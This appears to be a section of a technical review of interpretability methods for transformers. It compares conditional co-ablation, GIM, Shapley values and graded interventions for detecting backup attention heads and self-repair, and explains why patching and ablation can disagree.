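Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 cases of attention self-repair per input, depending on the model and dataset. On one measure from a standard benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the next-best method tested on every model. Circuits score higher on this measure when they favour the right answer even more strongly than the full model does. On a second measure, which tests how closely the circuit matches the model, GIM did about as well as an earlier gradient method.

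Correcting attention self-repair may account for little of GIM's advantage. When Edin and colleagues removed one change at a time on a related task, leaving out the higher temperature usually altered the scores by a few hundredths and sometimes improved them. Leaving out either of the other changes often worsened the scores far more.

GIM needs only ordinary forward and backward passes, and it corrects for reactions within attention and normalisation. It assumes that any disturbance would change all the interacting scores at once. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, in which case the joint effect is the wrong quantity to measure and GIM could overstate a score's importance. GIM's temperature correction also can't identify a later head that starts to matter only after a particular earlier head is removed.

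### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation looks for such heads by measuring each one twice. The researcher first chooses a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and then does the following for every other head u:

1. Ablate u in the intact model and record the change in the logits.
2. Ablate S, then ablate u as well, and record the additional change.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

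A positive score means that u matters more once S is removed. The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. An equal shift in all logits therefore has size zero, and a shift in the logit of a very improbable token adds little. The measure doesn't require knowing the right answer.

The two-input gates show what the second measurement adds. Let x be the primary set and y the candidate, both normally 1. The interaction is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

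| Gate | Effect of ablating y with x present | Effect of ablating y with x removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR gate, the whole effect comes from the interaction. In every row, the effect of y with x removed equals its original effect plus the interaction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the same holds for a larger primary set S. When S is removed, the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of all its interactions with members of S, in pairs, triples and larger groups, so there is no need to measure them separately.

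The paper also proves that some scores calculated in the intact model cannot distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Suppose a logit contains the term

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is not, and b is the backup's activity. An irrelevant component n appears nowhere in the formula. In the intact model, b and n are both 1. Since q is 1, the factor multiplying b is zero, so b has a gradient of zero and ablating it changes nothing. The same is true of n. Any score based only on a component's activity, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore rate them equally. Once q is 0, ablating b lowers the logit by 1 and ablating n still changes nothing.

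The proof covers only those three kinds of information. Attention patterns and similarities in activity between heads can still reveal a backup. In GPT-2 small, co-ablation identified the documented backups only slightly better than ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers.

### How well co-ablation finds backups

The main test was to pick out the eight documented backup heads from the 141 heads that are not name movers. The researchers report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking would give an expected AUC of 0.5.

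| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* with GradDrop, the best gradient or ablation score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from the subtraction, which discounts heads that matter in both conditions. Applying the same subtraction to AtP* raised its score to 0.938. Only four of the top eight heads in the co-ablation ranking were documented backups, but an AUC can be high despite such mistakes because most of the other 133 heads are easy to reject.

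The result depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Using each of these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.74. Rescaling by normalisation does not explain the success, since freezing the scaling factors raised the AUC to 0.983.

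The researchers then used the ranking to complete a circuit that lacked the backups. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared the drops in the logit difference. The gap between the drops was 0.47 for the incomplete circuit and 0.24 after they added the eight top-ranked heads. Adding eight random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50. Adding the top heads from a ranking based only on their effect with the name movers removed gave the smallest gap, 0.18, even though this ranking is much worse at finding the documented backups. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the added heads are the right ones.

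Removing all eleven documented heads together confirms that they form a redundant group. The logit difference fell by 1.30, leaving half of the original 2.57. That drop is about 1.9 times the sum of the single-head effects. Removing only the name movers lowered the difference by 0.28, and removing only the backups lowered it by 0.30.

The loss of 0.28 is 11% of the logit difference, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 5% for the same three heads. The later experiment used zero ablation, which deleted the constant part of the name movers' output that Wang and colleagues' mean ablation kept. It also used one template instead of 15 and started from a smaller logit difference. Neither study varied the ablation method and the templates separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the discrepancy.

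Outside this circuit, the evidence for co-ablation is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the researchers removed one of four kinds of primary set, then compared each head's co-ablation score with the loss from freezing that head. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the four main induction heads and ten more heads chosen by co-ablation. Choosing the ten this way did more damage than choosing them at random in all eight models, but it did more damage than choosing the next ten induction heads in only five. AtP* did slightly better than co-ablation on average. Greater damage also doesn't show that the chosen heads are backups.

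Co-ablation addresses the assumption that no other component can do the same job, but only relative to a primary set that the researcher already knows. A positive score also doesn't show whether the candidate was active all along, because duplicates and dormant backups both become more important when the primary set is removed. Computation is less of an obstacle, since scoring the 141 heads took 283 forward evaluations and the method needed about six minutes for an eight-billion-parameter model.

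### Averaging over many removals

A researcher who does not know the primary set can average over many possible ones. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a component's average incremental contribution over every order in which one could add the components. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates this with a neuron that has three inputs, and therefore six possible orders. As a formula, with N components and V(S) the model's performance when only the set S is working, the value of component i is

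(1/N) × sum over sets S without i of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of sets of that size without i)

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) shows that this value has three useful properties. A component that adds nothing to the performance of any set gets a value of zero. Two components that add the same amount to every set get equal values. If two measures of performance are added together, a component's value for the combined measure is the sum of its values for each.

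For the OR gate, whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of ½, and duplicates no longer look useless. But the inputs of an AND gate also get ½ each, because the second input raises the output from 0 to 1. A primary component and its dormant backup get ½ each as well, although only the primary contributed to the original answer.

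Shapley values don't require assuming that there are no duplicates, but they combine different kinds of use in one number. Researchers can't calculate them exactly for 144 heads, so they have to sample orders in which to remove the heads, and a typical order passes through many states in which about half the heads are missing.

Kramár and colleagues use a related method that can stay closer to the intact model. They replace random subsets of components, then compare the average effect of the subsets that include a given component with that of the subsets that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effects that AtP* may have missed. The comparison is unbiased if components do not interact. If they do, it has a small bias, which shrinks as the subsets get smaller. But smaller subsets are also less likely to include both a component and its duplicate.

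### Graded interventions

A researcher can weaken a component in steps instead of deleting it all at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the name movers' outputs by a quarter at a time. As the outputs shrank, the loss from ablating a backup head rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. A single complete deletion would have given only the first and last of these values, so it could not have shown whether the backups switch on at a threshold.

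Ahmad and colleagues use steps of this kind for their dose law. They compare results before and after overwriting a later neuron, with the core neurons altered in both cases, so any damage from the altered core alone cancels out.

This design also reveals overlapping sources. Three of the four models Ahmad and colleagues studied have two core neurons. Changing both altered the later neurons' contributions more than changing either one alone. At small doses, the combined response also exceeded the sum of the separate responses. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this excess to the signal that the unchanged core neuron still carried when they altered only the other.

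Large doses can give later components roles they do not normally have. A neuron in layer 27 of Qwen worked against the right answer throughout the normal range of the core's activity. Its contribution, summed over true and false statements, was −5.7 in the intact model. At doses well beyond the normal range, the contribution became positive and reached 8.7. A researcher who tested only an extreme dose might have mistaken the neuron for a backup.

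Graded interventions help with clean removal because small steps keep activity close to normal. They also let researchers measure the model's reaction instead of assuming there is none. They require more runs, and Ahmad and colleagues' version also needs matched prompts with opposite answers. Weakening one component in steps will still show no effect if a fully effective duplicate remains untouched.

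### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Patching and ablation can give contradictory results even without self-repair. When several components add to a score whose sign determines the answer, patching one component measures the difference between its contributions on two inputs, while ablating it measures its contribution on one input. Khemais shows that the two tests can disagree in this way for any number of components from two up.

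Patching and ablation give different results because they substitute different values, not because changing activity differs from changing weights. Khemais proves that removing a direction from one component's activity has the same effect on the rest of the model as removing it from the component's output weights. In small trained transformers, the two versions differed by less than 0.00001 logits.

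One of these transformers had learned to look up values by a key, with a marker showing whether the key was literal or encoded. Patching the first MLP layer with its activity from the other format flipped the answer in 85% of pairs. Ablating the relevant weights left 57% of answers correct in the tested format. The layer's information was enough to change the answer, but it was not always necessary for a correct one.

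The theory also covers ablating a set of components together. Suppose the score is 6 on input A and −2 on input B, and the set contributes 4 on A and −4 on B. Removing the set leaves a score of 2 on both, so the model still answers A correctly but always gets B wrong. Khemais proves that the two scores both equal their original average after the ablation exactly when the removed contributions average zero across the pair and no other component distinguishes the inputs. A test that used only A would miss the loss, so a sensitive test of this kind of ablation needs both inputs.

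Real networks often violate these conditions. In one transformer, removing a single head made the model treat 93% of literal keys as encoded. Removing the same head and the MLP layer in its block made the model treat 98% of encoded keys as literal. After each ablation, the model still handled at least 96% of keys in the other format correctly. The larger ablation reversed the error instead of increasing it, mainly because the contributions it removed did not average zero.

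The theory also assumes that removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged, and freezing enforces this. Khemais compared predictions based on frozen activity with the behaviour of the edited networks for 39 ablations. For some ablations, the largest error exceeded 10 logits. The larger an ablation's largest error, the less often the predicted answer matched the network's actual answer (a rank correlation of −0.83). A calculation with frozen components can therefore isolate a component's contribution but still poorly predict what the model does without that component.

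### Whether conditional effects describe the intact model

One could object that a head's effect after other heads have been removed describes a damaged model, while the original question was what the intact model uses. How serious this objection is depends on what "uses" means.

The objection has little force against a claim that the model could fall back on a component, because that claim is about what happens after a failure, and the researcher has to cause one to test it. The result still applies only to the failure tested. Zeroing three heads may activate different backup components than giving those heads misleading input would.

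The objection is correct if the claim is that the output depended on a particular component. The test of that claim is to remove the component alone from the intact model, and a larger effect in a damaged model cannot change the result. Removing the name movers and backups together supports the claim that the intact model depended on them as a group. GPT-2 small needed at least some of those eleven heads to keep its full preference for the right name, even though it did not need any one of the backups.

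It is harder to tell whether a component contributed to the original answer. The dormant backup in the formula contributes nothing before the removal, yet its importance then grows just as that of a full duplicate would, even though the duplicate had contributed all along. The researcher therefore also needs a measurement from the intact model, such as the direct effects of 2.52 for the name movers and 0.57 for the backups.

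Ahmad and colleagues found that later components already respond to small changes in an earlier signal, which partly answers the objection. This is good evidence that not every response is a product of damage, though the researchers imposed the changes themselves. The finding also doesn't show that a component that can respond contributes on a particular sentence. If the name movers' signal is strong, the backups may add almost nothing.

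But the name movers' output presumably varies from sentence to sentence, and the backups' graded response suggests they would add more where that output is weak. If so, the backups would contribute to some answers even in the undamaged model. A researcher could test this without ablation by checking whether the backups' direct effects are larger on sentences where the name movers' direct effects are smaller.
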